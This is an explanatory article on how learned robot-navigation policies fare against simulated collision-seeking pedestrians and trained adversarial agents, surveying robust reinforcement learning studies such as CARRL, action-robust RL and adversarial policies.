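# Collision-seeking pedestrians and the limits of observation robustness in learned robot navigation

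## How does a robot learn to move among people, and what can go wrong?

Social robot navigation is the study of how robots move through spaces they share with people, such as pavements, shopping malls and airport halls. The robot has to reach its destination without hitting anyone, and it usually can't know where the people around it intend to go. Over the past decade, much of the work has turned to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns its behaviour by trial and error, mostly in simulation.

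The simulated people in that training generally either avoid the robot or ignore it. A collision-seeking pedestrian is a simulated person who steers at the robot. Observation robustness is the ability to act well when the sensors misreport where things are. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) presents a defence against misreported positions, CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning), and then tests it on a pedestrian who tries to hit the robot and whose position is reported perfectly. The reasons to expect the defence to work or fail in that test depend on how such a robot learns.

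### One robot, one pedestrian

A robot might have to cross a plaza to a doorway while one pedestrian walks towards it. The CARRL paper simulates a similar task, with two agents on an empty plane and the robot moving at 1 metre per second.

The *state* is the full description of the situation at one instant, including where both parties are, how fast and in what direction they are moving, how wide they are, and where each is headed. The robot receives only part of the state, called its *observation*, which consists of its own goal, the two radii, and the pedestrian's position and velocity. In *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Chen and How (2019) treat another agent's position, velocity and radius as visible, and its destination and preferred speed as hidden.

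An *action* is a move the robot can make at each step. Here there are eleven, all changes of heading, spaced evenly from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. The *reward* is a numerical score for the result: 1 for reaching the doorway, −0.25 for a collision, and 0 for everything else, including running out of time. A *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action. The *transition model* gives the probability of each possible next state, based on the present state and the robot's action.

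The *Q-value* is the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes a certain action now and acts well afterwards. A discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a quick arrival is worth more than a slow one. In an invented example, γ is 0.95 per second. If the robot drives straight on and the pedestrian steps aside, it reaches the doorway in 10 seconds, which is worth 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. If the pedestrian does not step aside, they collide after 3 seconds, which ends the run and is worth about −0.21. A detour takes 12 seconds and is worth about 0.54, so driving straight on is the better choice only if the pedestrian steps aside more than about 93 times in 100.

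So the Q-value of "straight on" is partly a statement about the robot's route and partly a forecast of someone else's manners.

### How the robot gets its Q-values

If the transition model were known, the Q-values would follow from it. Writing s for the state, a for the action, s′ for the next state, R for the reward and P for the transition model, the best achievable values satisfy

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

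where the sum runs over possible next states and the maximum over the robot's next actions a′. But nobody can write down P for a plaza with a person in it. Q-learning gets round this by experience, as Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots*, set out in their survey of the field. The robot starts with arbitrary values, takes an action, notes the reward r and the state s′ it ends up in, and corrects its estimate a little:

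Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on one step of experience, and α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. A table could hold the values for a handful of states, but positions on a plaza vary continuously, so deep Q-learning uses a neural network instead (a deep Q-network, or DQN). The network takes in an observation and outputs one value for each action, of which there are eleven here. It trains on stored past experience as well as on the latest step. The CARRL paper used a small network, with two layers of 64 units, and trained it for 400,000 steps. At the start, the robot moved at random half the time to learn what its actions led to, and this share fell to 5% as training went on. After training, an ordinary DQN takes the action with the highest value.

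P affects the correction rule only through the next state, s′, and does not appear in the rule itself. The pedestrian has already moved by the time the robot records s′, so the average reflects how that pedestrian tends to behave.

### The people in the simulator

Who the robot practises with therefore matters a good deal. Everett and colleagues drew the other agent in their CARRL training environment from four fixed types, all standard in this line of research.

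The simplest is static and just stands there. Next comes the "non-cooperative" agent, which walks straight to its own goal at constant speed and takes no notice of the robot. (The name is a little unfortunate, since this agent is indifferent and means no harm.)

The third type follows Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance, or ORCA. ORCA belongs to a family of geometric methods in which an agent works out which velocities would lead to a collision and picks, from the rest, the one closest to its preferred velocity. It is reciprocal because each of two agents does half of the avoiding. If two walkers on a head-on course need a combined 40 centimetres per second of sideways motion to pass safely, each supplies 20, without communicating. The method plans only one step ahead. It relies on frequent recalculation and on the other agent doing its half.

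The fourth type is itself a learned policy, GA3C-CADRL, from the 2019 paper by Everett and colleagues. It was trained in simulated groups, first of two to four agents and then of up to ten, with walking speeds between 0.5 and 2 metres per second. Some agents stood still, some walked straight ahead, and the rest followed the policy being trained. Its reward also penalised coming within 20 centimetres of another agent, so it keeps a small distance even when no collision is imminent.

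None of the four ever tries to hit the robot. The consequence is easiest to see if the transition model is split in two. Let o be the pedestrian's move and μ(o | s) the probability of that move in state s. Then

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ μ(o | s) · F(s′ | s, a, o)

where the sum runs over the pedestrian's possible moves and F is plain kinematics: where two bodies end up if they move in these ways. F stays the same whoever is walking. μ is the pedestrian's own policy, and it sits inside P. Change the pedestrian's habits and P changes, although the plaza, the robot and the laws of motion are what they were. The 2019 paper makes the same point from the robot's side. Other agents' actions depend on their policies and hidden goals, so the transition model is unknown.

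That paper also presents it as an advantage that the method does not assume other agents follow any particular rule of behaviour. The equations make no such assumption, which improves on earlier versions that assumed everyone would keep walking at constant velocity. The claim is less true of the trained network, because its values are averages over the agents it met in training. The CARRL paper notes in passing that the action values carry information about how cooperative the other agent is.

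Suppose the robot on the plaza has learned that going straight is worth 0.60 and the detour 0.54, and it now meets someone who wants a collision. The true value of going straight is −0.21. The detour's value is also wrong, because 0.54 is correct only if the pedestrian doesn't follow the robot. Nothing in the network's output indicates either error.

There is good reason to train a robot on cooperative pedestrians. A planner that predicts everyone's path and assumes that no one will adjust can find no clear way across the plaza and stop, which is called the freezing robot problem. The usual solution is to assume some cooperation, and Kabir and Mysorewala describe an entire class of navigation methods that assume people cooperate and do not behave as adversaries. People mostly do cooperate. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, spent a week at each of two sites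 in Seoul walking alongside commercial delivery robots, and found that people consistently gave way while the robots rarely did. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed cleaning robots in a large European airport and describe walking in public as mutual adjustment, in which one party's change of course prompts a change in the other's. A robot trained on pedestrians who never adjust would be badly prepared for any of these places.

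### A false position and a real turn

Two quite different things can now go wrong on the plaza.

In one kind of failure, the robot's sensors are wrong. Say the robot and the pedestrian each have a radius of 30 centimetres, so they touch when their centres are 60 centimetres apart. The pedestrian is walking in a straight line that will pass 50 centimetres from the robot's centre, but the sensors measure that distance as 70 centimetres. The robot drives on, expecting to clear the pedestrian by 10 centimetres, and clips them. The pedestrian did nothing unusual. The error may come from noise or from an attacker who tampers with the data. In either case, it is called an *observation adversary*, which changes what the robot observes but not the world itself.

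In the other case, the sensors are perfect. A pedestrian is on course to pass two metres away from the robot, but turns towards it shortly before the two draw level. The robot detects the turn at once and measures the pedestrian's position and velocity correctly. But it misjudges what the pedestrian will do next, because in training, people on that heading were crossing to destinations of their own and either carried on in a straight line or made room. This pedestrian will instead turn again. Such a pedestrian is a *behavioural adversary*, one whom the robot sees correctly but who moves so as to make it fail.

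A false position leads the robot to use sound Q-values for the wrong situation, whereas when the pedestrian really turns, the robot perceives the situation correctly but uses Q-values learned from a different kind of pedestrian.

Each threat has its own formal setting, and both build on the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition model, rewards and a discount factor. For false observations, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It adds a set B(s) of states that an adversary may show the robot when the true state is s. On the plaza, B(s) might contain every state in which the pedestrian stands within 20 centimetres of their real position and everything else is unchanged. The adversary shows the robot one member of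 this set, ν(s). The robot chooses its action based on ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. The limit on B(s) matters because an adversary who could show the robot anything would make the problem trivial.

Even with that limit, the policy that is best without an adversary can earn nothing once one is present. Zhang and colleagues show this in a toy example with three states, where a policy that acts at random still earns something. They also prove that, with an adversary, there may be no policy that is best in every state.

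The natural setting for hostile behaviour is the *two-player Markov game*, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from their own setting. Both players see the true state, both act, and the next state depends on both actions. The Q-value becomes Q(s, a, o), the value of the robot's action a in state s when the opponent plays o. In the simplest version, the minimax game, the opponent's only aim is to minimise the robot's reward. Ordinary Q-learning averages over the pedestrian's moves within P, but here the move is an explicit argument, so the robot can compute the most damaging reply to each of its actions.

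In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) divide the wider literature on robust learning in the same way, into robustness to perturbed inputs and robustness to altered dynamics. A pedestrian who changes habits counts as altered dynamics.

### Why simulate someone who wants to be hit

Few people want to collide with a robot, but one reason to simulate pedestrians who aim at it is to stress-test its navigation. Among all the ways a person of a given speed and agility could move, some are the worst for the robot, and a simulated attacker is an attempt to find them. A robot that copes with the true worst case also copes with milder ones, including the person on the phone who drifts across its path. At the busier of their two Seoul sites, Cheon and Shin saw many unintentional near-collisions, because few people looked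 down far enough to notice a knee-high machine. The stress test works only as far as the simulated attacker is the worst case, and a robot tuned to expect attackers may be useless among ordinary people.

The other reason is that some people get in the way on purpose. *Why do children abuse robots?* (Kanda, Nomura and colleagues, 2016) describes a field study in a shopping mall where children had sworn at a robot, repeatedly blocked its path, and sometimes kicked and punched it. The researchers interviewed children who had behaved this way to find out why. Adults also mistreat robots. Billy Penn (2026), a local news site, reported that within three weeks of delivery robots arriving in central Philadelphia in 2026, people had sat on them, sprayed graffiti on them and kicked one over. The same article describes experiments by Lindsay Ouellette at Temple University on what makes people kick a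 robot. Ouellette had expected a malfunctioning robot to provoke the most aggression, but found that a $100 reward was the stronger motive.

These reports show that people deliberately interfere with robots, but give little evidence of how often. Most of this interference is not collision-seeking in the strict sense. Tipping over a parked robot, for example, does not defeat its navigation policy. The children who kept stepping into the mall robot's path come closest to the simulated attacker, but even they were blocking the robot, which is less harmful than running into it.

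## How can a simulated pedestrian be made to seek a collision, and how is its strength set?

In the CARRL experiment, a single number controls whether a simulated pedestrian goes after the robot and how strongly. Everett and colleagues call it the *collaboration coefficient*, λ, and it runs from 0.5 down to −1.

At λ = 0.5 the pedestrian is an ordinary ORCA agent, which does half of the avoiding. At λ = 0 it walks straight to its goal and ignores the robot. The new behaviour starts when λ is below zero. The robot has already trained with both of the first two kinds of pedestrian, and both are available ready-made. The documentation of gym-collision-avoidance, an open-source simulator for this line of research, lists an ORCA policy and a constant-velocity walker.

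A pedestrian with a negative λ chooses its target at random once a second. With probability |λ|, it aims at the robot's projected future position. Otherwise, it heads for its own goal. At λ = −1, it always aims at the robot.

It matters that the pedestrian aims at the robot's future position. Suppose the robot is driving east at 1 metre per second, and a pedestrian who walks at the same speed stands 3 metres further east and 3 metres to the north. If the pedestrian heads for the robot's current position, the robot will have left by the time they get there. If they aim for where it will be in 3 seconds, they walk due south and arrive at the same time as the robot.

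### One encounter at λ = −0.3

A ten-second encounter with a pedestrian whose λ is −0.3 has ten draws, each with a 30% chance of pursuit, so the pedestrian pursues the robot for 3 seconds on average. In 2.8% of these encounters (0.7 to the tenth power), it never pursues the robot and behaves like an ordinary pedestrian throughout.

Most of those ten seconds probably don't matter, because the pedestrian and the robot are too far apart. If only three seconds are critical, the pedestrian pursues in at least one of them in 66% of encounters (1 − 0.7³) and in all three in only 2.7%. In the 34% of encounters with no pursuit during those three seconds, the pedestrian may have pursued the robot from farther away, but it behaves like any other pedestrian when the two are close. A collision rate measured at λ = −0.3 is therefore an average over encounters with very different amounts of pursuit at close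 range.

### The script as a mixture

The script has a compact mathematical form. If μ(o | s) is again the probability that the pedestrian makes move o in state s, then at the moment of each draw

μ_λ(o | s) = (1 − |λ|) · μ_goal(o | s) + |λ| · μ_pursue(o | s)

where μ_goal is the neutral walker and μ_pursue the one who always aims at the robot. The transition model weights the outcome of each pedestrian move by μ, so it becomes a mixture in the same proportions:

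P_λ(s′ | s, a) = (1 − |λ|) · P_goal(s′ | s, a) + |λ| · P_pursue(s′ | s, a)

Everett and colleagues attribute the extra collisions they see at more negative λ to a transition model that differs increasingly from the one in training. The formula implies that, in any given state, the gap between P_λ and the neutral walker's model grows in proportion to |λ|.

The mixture is over one-second blocks, but a simulator normally updates more often than that. If it updated five times a second and the pedestrian drew afresh at every update, a full second of pursuit would come up 0.24% of the time at λ = −0.3. With one draw a second, it comes up 30% of the time. Drawing once a second therefore produces short, deliberate charges instead of a jittery walk. It also makes the pedestrian's behaviour at a given instant depend on the last draw, which the robot can't see and can at best infer from the pedestrian's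 direction of motion.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, had earlier used a mixture of the same form to define a kind of robustness. In their *probabilistic action-robust* formulation, the robot chooses actions by its policy π, but with probability α an adversary's policy π̄ takes over:

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α) · π(a | s) + α · π̄(a | s)

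The value of π is the reward it earns against the most damaging π̄, and the aim is to find the policy that maximizes this value. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) studies the same setting, with an adversary who gains control with probability at most ρ.

The algebra is the same as in the λ script, but here the adversary changes the robot's steering. A robot that selects a straight path might swerve left, as if pushed, while the pedestrian's behavior stays the same. The adversary can also intervene at every step and takes the worst available action, whereas the CARRL pedestrian follows a fixed aiming rule.

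Because of these differences, a robot trained with α = 0.3 has no guarantee against a pedestrian with λ = −0.3. Tessler and colleagues show that their problem is equivalent to preparing for the worst transition model in a set where every model mixes normal events with those that would follow if the robot had acted differently. On the plaza, all of these models contain the usual pedestrian, never one who turns to follow the robot. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), also separates the two problems. It classes the work of Tessler and colleagues under uncertain actions, and differences between the training and test environments under uncertain transitions. Its examples of such differences include surrounding drivers with unfamiliar habits.

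Tessler and colleagues also define an alternative in which the adversary interferes at every step but only partly controls the action. The robot executes a blend of (1 − α) times its own choice plus α times the adversary's. Suppose the robot wants to go straight, the adversary wants to turn 30 degrees left, and α is 0.3. Under the probabilistic version, the robot turns the full 30 degrees in three steps out of ten, while under the blend it turns 9 degrees in every step. The average turn is the same, but the best defence may differ. Tessler and colleagues prove that a robot facing occasional takeovers always has a best policy that involves no randomness, while a robot facing the blend may have to randomise.

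A designer can also limit the size of the interference directly. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) let the adversary add at most ε to each component of the robot's action, so a larger ε means a stronger adversary. A pedestrian limited in this way would steer slightly towards the robot the whole time without ever charging at it, which no setting of λ can produce.

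### Equal steps, unequal danger

Positive values of λ set the pedestrian's share of the avoiding, and negative values set how often it charges at the robot. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0 removes the pedestrian's half of the sideways motion, while lowering it from 0 to −0.5 adds a charge every other second on average. These effects have no common unit, so λ is not a single scale from friendly to hostile, and the two changes can't be treated as equal just because both steps are 0.5 long.

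The scale is also uneven for negative λ. Doubling |λ| from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the average time in pursuit, from 3 to 6 seconds in every ten. If catching the robot takes three seconds of unbroken pursuit, the chance that a ten-second encounter contains such a stretch rises from about 16% to 70%. If one second of pursuit at any point in the three critical seconds is enough, the chance rises from 66% to 94%. How fast the danger grows with |λ| therefore depends on how much pursuit a collision requires, which depends on the robot.

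Research on self-driving cars offers a measured example of an uneven scale. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, trained a simulated car to interfere with a car under test. Its reward contains

sin(α) · (attack score) + cos(α) · (progress score)

plus terms for leaving the road and for collisions. The attack score goes up when the attacker stays near the other car, slows it down, brakes hard close to it or sits in its path. At α = 0 only the attacker's own progress counts, and at 90 degrees only the attack does. The attacking car receives α as an input, so one trained network covers the whole range. The car under test isn't told the setting.

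Guo and colleagues tried five evenly spaced values of α. The share of runs that ended in a collision was as follows.

| α | Rule-based car, intersection | Learned policy, intersection | Rule-based car, merging from a ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9° | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 27° | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 45° | 28% | 44% | 8% |
| 63° | 96% | 100% | 18% |
| 81° | 98% | 96% | 16% |

At the intersection, nearly all of the change in collision rate happens as α rises from 27 to 63 degrees. This is partly by design. The attacker loses a point for a collision at settings up to 27 degrees and gains one at the higher settings, so its goal changes abruptly along a scale that looks continuous. Guo and colleagues present α as a fine-grained control over difficulty. This describes the reward weights fairly, but the collision rates hardly change at either end of the range.

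The last column gives results for the same rule-based car and the same five strength settings on a different road layout. The strongest attacker causes a collision in 16% of runs there, compared with 98% on the other layout. A strength setting therefore means little unless the robot and the scene are reported with it.

### Constant attack is not the worst attack

At λ = −1 the pedestrian pursues the robot throughout the encounter. This is the most frequent use of one aiming rule, but not necessarily the worst case for the robot. The pedestrian aims at where the robot is heading and ignores how it will react, whereas someone who knew that the robot always swerves right could go and stand on its right. Constant pursuit also gives the robot early warning. A pedestrian who walks a harmless course and turns toward the robot at the last moment may be harder to avoid, despite attacking for a much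 smaller part of the encounter.

*Keep on Going* (2025), a study of walking humanoid robots, shows how much timing can matter. Its adversary learns both when and how to disturb the robot. It leaves the robot alone on flat ground, where the robot is stable, then applies a few disturbances as the robot moves onto a staircase, and the robot falls. This attack is mild if measured by how often it disturbs the robot. The λ pedestrian cannot time its charges this way, because its draws do not depend on the situation.

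A robot that survives λ = −1 has therefore withstood only one scripted attacker. Finding stronger attackers usually means training them against the robot so that they learn their own methods.

### Attacking well instead of often

Strength can also mean skill. Game theory has a standard model of players who usually choose good moves but sometimes make mistakes, which it calls *bounded rationality*. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, use it to control an adversary. If Q(s, o) is the reward the robot can still expect after the adversary makes move o, the adversary chooses that move with probability proportional to

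exp(−Q(s, o) / τ)

This is a *softmax* rule, and τ is its *temperature*. At a very high temperature all moves are equally likely. As τ approaches zero, the adversary always picks the most harmful one.

Suppose the pedestrian has three possible moves, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to an attacker. At temperature 1, it chooses the best move 51% of the time and the useless move 19% of the time. At temperature 0.1, it chooses the best move 99% of the time.

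A softmax attacker makes most of its mistakes when the choice of move matters little, whereas the λ pedestrian at λ = −0.3 passes up 70% of its chances however good they are. Suppose the temperature is still 0.1 but the three moves are worth 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, as they might be when the robot is far away. The attacker then picks the best move only 37% of the time. When the robot comes close and the values spread out again, that rises back to 99%. The softmax rule therefore provides some of the timing that made the humanoid's adversary so effective.

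Temperature has its own drawbacks as a scale. It depends on the units of reward, so multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. At its weak end, the pedestrian moves at random, unlike the λ = 0 walker, who heads for a destination. The attacker also needs an estimate of Q(s, o), which requires knowing how the robot will respond, whereas the λ script needs only the robot's position and velocity.

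Reddi and colleagues use the temperature mainly for training. A fully rational adversary makes learning very hard at the start, so they begin with one that acts randomly and lower its temperature as the robot improves.

### What the attacker can physically do

However often or cleverly a pedestrian attacks, its top speed and acceleration limit what it can do. Suppose a pedestrian is on course to pass two metres from the robot's centre, and the two touch when their centres are 60 centimetres apart. The pedestrian then has to move 1.4 metres sideways to hit the robot. With a maximum sideways acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a top sideways speed of 1 metre per second, this takes 1.9 seconds, so if the robot holds its course, the pedestrian must start turning at least that long before it would pass. Doubling both limits cuts the time to 1.2 seconds, which lets the pedestrian turn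 later and leaves the robot much less time to react. Whether the robot can escape at all depends on such limits, above all on the ratio of the pedestrian's speed to the robot's, which is the subject of the theory of pursuit games.

Researchers often build such limits into the actions available to the attacker. In *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo, 2025), a simulated hostile obstacle controls only its sideways velocity, between −1 and 1, so it can block a robot but can't chase it.

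A limit can also keep an attack plausible. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) tests software that predicts where vehicles will go. The attack shifts another vehicle's path by at most 0.9 metres. A vehicle 1.7 metres wide has that much room on either side in a 3.5-metre lane, so it stays in its lane. Pedestrians have no lanes from which to derive such a limit, so the tester has to decide what a person could reasonably do.

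The pedestrian's physical limits are independent of λ, which sets only where the pedestrian aims. A sprinter and a slow walker can both have λ = −0.3, but they are not equally dangerous.

### Keeping the task solvable

All of these scales describe the attacker, but strength can also be defined by what the robot can still achieve under attack. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. A robot can't learn from attacks so strong that no behaviour earns any reward, and it doesn't learn to cope with attacks if they are too weak. The right strength also changes from place to place. In their example, a robot can recover from a heavy disturbance on open ground, but the same disturbance is fatal on a narrow bridge. If there is another route, the robot should learn to take it. Otherwise, the attack has to stay weak enough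 on the bridge for the robot to get across.

They therefore require every attack to satisfy

Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α · (Q_normal − Q_worst)

for each state and action. Q_normal is the best value the robot can reach when nobody interferes, Q_worst the best it can reach against the strongest permitted attack, and Q_attack the best it can reach against this one, once it has adapted. In the earlier plaza example, driving straight on was worth 0.60 if the pedestrian stepped aside and −0.21 if they collided. Take those as Q_normal and Q_worst. With α = 0.6, the attacker must leave the robot a way to earn at least 0.28. A larger α means a milder attack here, whereas Tessler and colleagues and Guo and colleagues use a larger α for a stronger one.

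Schott and colleagues point out that a mixture like the one behind λ gives no such assurance. It keeps the transition model close to normal, but a small change in the model can remove most of the reward. For example, the λ = −0.3 pedestrian behaves normally 70% of the time, but if any pursuit within the three critical seconds leads to a collision, the robot gets through only 34% of the time, and about a third of the reward gap remains.

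The choice of α also affects which route the robot should prefer. On the plaza, the detour was worth 0.54 and going straight was worth 0.60. Suppose that under the strongest attack the detour ends in a timeout, worth 0, and going straight ends in a collision, worth −0.21. If the attacker reduces the robot's value as much as the rule allows, the detour is better at α = 0.6, by 0.32 to 0.28. At α = 0.8 the attacker is milder, and going straight is slightly better, by about 0.44 to 0.43.

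Some evidence suggests that the idea works, though none of it involves pedestrians. In a toy grid world where the attacker tampered with the robot's movements, a robot trained with a standard worst-case method was so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while one trained with the reward-preserving version at α = 0.3 reached the goal. In the larger experiments, the attacker altered only the observations of a simulated two-legged runner, using a trained network that predicted the runner's reward for each attack size. Runners trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well against a wide range of attack sizes, and α = 0.6 was best. Runners trained against one fixed size were robust mainly to that size.

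Schott and colleagues leave deep-learning experiments with altered dynamics or several agents for later work. Applying the method to a collision-seeking pedestrian would require estimating, at every moment of the encounter, how much reward a well-prepared robot could still earn.

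## What does an adversary find when it is trained against the robot?

A researcher can let the pedestrian learn by trial and error how to make the robot fail, instead of scripting the pedestrian's aim. The researcher first freezes the robot's policy, so that the robot keeps responding as it did at the end of its training. The researcher then trains the pedestrian, usually with a reward that is either the negative of the robot's own or a bonus for a collision.

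Freezing the robot turns a game between two players into an ordinary learning problem for one. During the robot's training, the pedestrian's habits were part of the transition model. Now the roles are reversed. If π(a | s) is the probability that the frozen robot takes action a in state s, and F is again plain kinematics, then a pedestrian who makes move o faces the transition model

P_ped(s′ | s, o) = Σ π(a | s) · F(s′ | s, a, o)

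where the sum runs over the robot's actions. To the pedestrian, the robot is now just a part of the environment that happens to move, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can look for the most damaging way to behave around it.

The method goes back to *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which calls the resulting behaviour an *adversarial policy* and the frozen agent the *victim*. The paper argues that freezing the victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) applies the same method to traffic. It takes a car that has learned to drive among rule-based vehicles and trains the other vehicles to make it fail.

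### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs little inside knowledge. Gleave and colleagues let the adversary observe the victim's actions without limit, but not the weights or internal activity of the victim's network. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) lists what else can stay hidden, including the network's architecture, training settings, value function and training reward. Their attacker replaces that reward with a simple indicator of whether the victim completed its task. The attacker does have to know the current state, which on a plaza means seeing where the robot is and how it is moving.

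The main difficulty for an attacker is getting enough practice. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps. At five steps a second, a person practising on a real delivery robot would need 46 days without a break. In practice, the attacker needs either a simulator with a copy of the robot's policy, or a similar robot to practise on and some luck that the attack carries over.

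### Winning by lying down

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated humanoid robots in games where one side's win is the other's loss. The victims had already trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps by *self-play*, meaning against earlier versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for less than 3% as many steps as its victim.

In one game, *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. The ordinary blocker, trained through self-play, wins 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker wins 86% of the time and never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched.

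To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. They changed nothing else.

| | Ordinary blocker wins | Trained adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Runner is masked | 78% | 1% at most |

Masking hurts the runner against the ordinary blocker, as expected, but almost eliminates its losses to the adversary. This means the adversary's body was never physically in the way, and the runner lost because of what it saw.

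This failure differs from the false position and the real turn on the plaza. The runner's sensors are accurate, and the opponent is easy to predict because it lies on the ground and does very little. The best way to run is the same as on an empty field. But the runner's network takes the opponent's coordinates as input, and it produces bad actions for these coordinates. A behavioural adversary can therefore win by causing observations that are accurate but unfamiliar.

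In most cases, the adversary has to search for specific positions that make the victim fail, because unfamiliar behavior alone is not enough. Gleave and colleagues also tested an opponent that moved at random and one that went limp, neither of which the victims had met in training. Both won less than 1% of the time in *You Shall Not Pass* and in a sumo game, but 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out called *Kick and Defend*.

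The method had weaker results in sumo. A humanoid wrestler loses if it falls over, so the adversary could not win by collapsing and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less often than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged "ant" bodies. Gleave and colleagues link this to the adversary controlling less of the victim's input, with 15 numbers for an ant's joints compared with 24 for a humanoid's.

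A better search can find other weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues gave the adversary a bonus for exploring new situations. In *You Shall Not Pass*, their adversary learned to intercept the runner and knock it down. It won 83.91% of games, more than the earlier method won in their own comparison but less than the 86% that Gleave and colleagues had reported.

For a robot on a plaza, this means that a hostile pedestrian may do harm in two ways at once, by walking into the robot and by standing where its network has had little training. A collision rate doesn't distinguish between these. Masking the pedestrian from the robot's input can't separate them either, because the robot needs to see the pedestrian to avoid a collision. There is some reason for optimism, since the robot's input contains only a handful of numbers about the pedestrian, far fewer than the joints of a humanoid.

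### Two boxes and a road

Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether so little input is enough for an attack. In their toy world, a robot has to carry two boxes to a cart. It earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it down on the cart, so the most it can earn is 6. It loses 0.005 points per time step, and an episode ends after 500 steps if the boxes are not yet on the cart. A simulated human moves about on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The human is irrelevant to the task and can't touch the robot, block it or take its boxes.

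The robot perceives everything perfectly. Its input is twelve numbers: the positions of both agents, both boxes and the cart, and how many boxes each agent is holding. Its policy network has two layers of 64 units, the same size as the network in the CARRL experiment.

Lim and Soh trained five robots, which differed only in their random seeds, for 800,000 steps each alongside a human who took random actions. They then froze each robot and trained three adversarial humans against it, also for 800,000 steps, using the negative of the robot's reward as theirs. They tested each pairing for 30 episodes.

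With the random human, all five robots came close to the maximum return in every episode. With adversaries trained against them, their mean returns fell by up to 126%. A fall of more than 100% is possible because the time penalty can make returns negative. A robot that does nothing for 500 steps ends up with −2.5. A drop of 126% takes a return of 5.5 to about −1.4, so the worst-hit robot earned on average about one of its six possible points before the penalty.

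The adversaries succeeded mostly by loitering. The human stayed in a small area near the edge of the map, and the robot stopped moving. In one typical episode, the human loitered in a corner while the robot was on its way to the second box, and the robot froze until time ran out.

The attacks also worked against robots that the adversary had not been trained against. One robot's return fell by 6.05 points when it faced an adversary trained against a different robot. Another robot's return fell more with an adversary trained against a different robot than with its own. Lim and Soh conclude that an attacker may not need any access to the target. That is plausible, but these robots shared a task, a learning algorithm and a network design, so the attacks were transferred only between similar robots.

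The robot reacted to a human who couldn't affect it because it had never learned to ignore the human. Lim and Soh found that the weights connecting the human's position to the rest of the network had not shrunk to zero during training. The robot hadn't needed to learn to ignore the human, because a human who picks a new random action at every step mostly stays near one spot, so the robot had seen only a small part of the area the human could reach.

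Lim and Soh therefore trained new robots with a human who covered much more ground, walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before choosing another. The effect disappeared. Across all pairings of five robots and fifteen adversaries, the lowest mean return was 5.27, and nearly all the rest were between 5.5 and 5.6. The new robots still had substantial weights on the human's position, so they had not learned to ignore it. Lim and Soh suggest that the robots had learned to respond to it correctly, but leave the question open.

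This is encouraging, because wider coverage takes little effort and needs no adversary. But Lim and Soh do not make clear whether they trained new adversaries against the new robots. This matters because when Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against its adversary, the old adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%, but a newly trained one won at least as often as the old one had before the retraining. Lim and Soh also doubt that anyone could cover the space of possible observations so thoroughly in a more complex setting.

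### Adversaries that aim for a collision

A collision is impossible in the box task, but *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) rewarded an adversary for causing one, in a toy world even simpler than the box task. A robot crosses a six-by-six grid from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for a collision and loses 1 for each other move. An episode also ends after 100 steps.

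Two of the adversaries follow scripted patrols near the goal, one covering three cells and the other five. Both patrols pass through the goal's only two neighbouring cells, but the shorter one spends more of its time there. The third adversary starts in the same corner as the robot and uses Q-learning, with a reward of 100 points for each collision.

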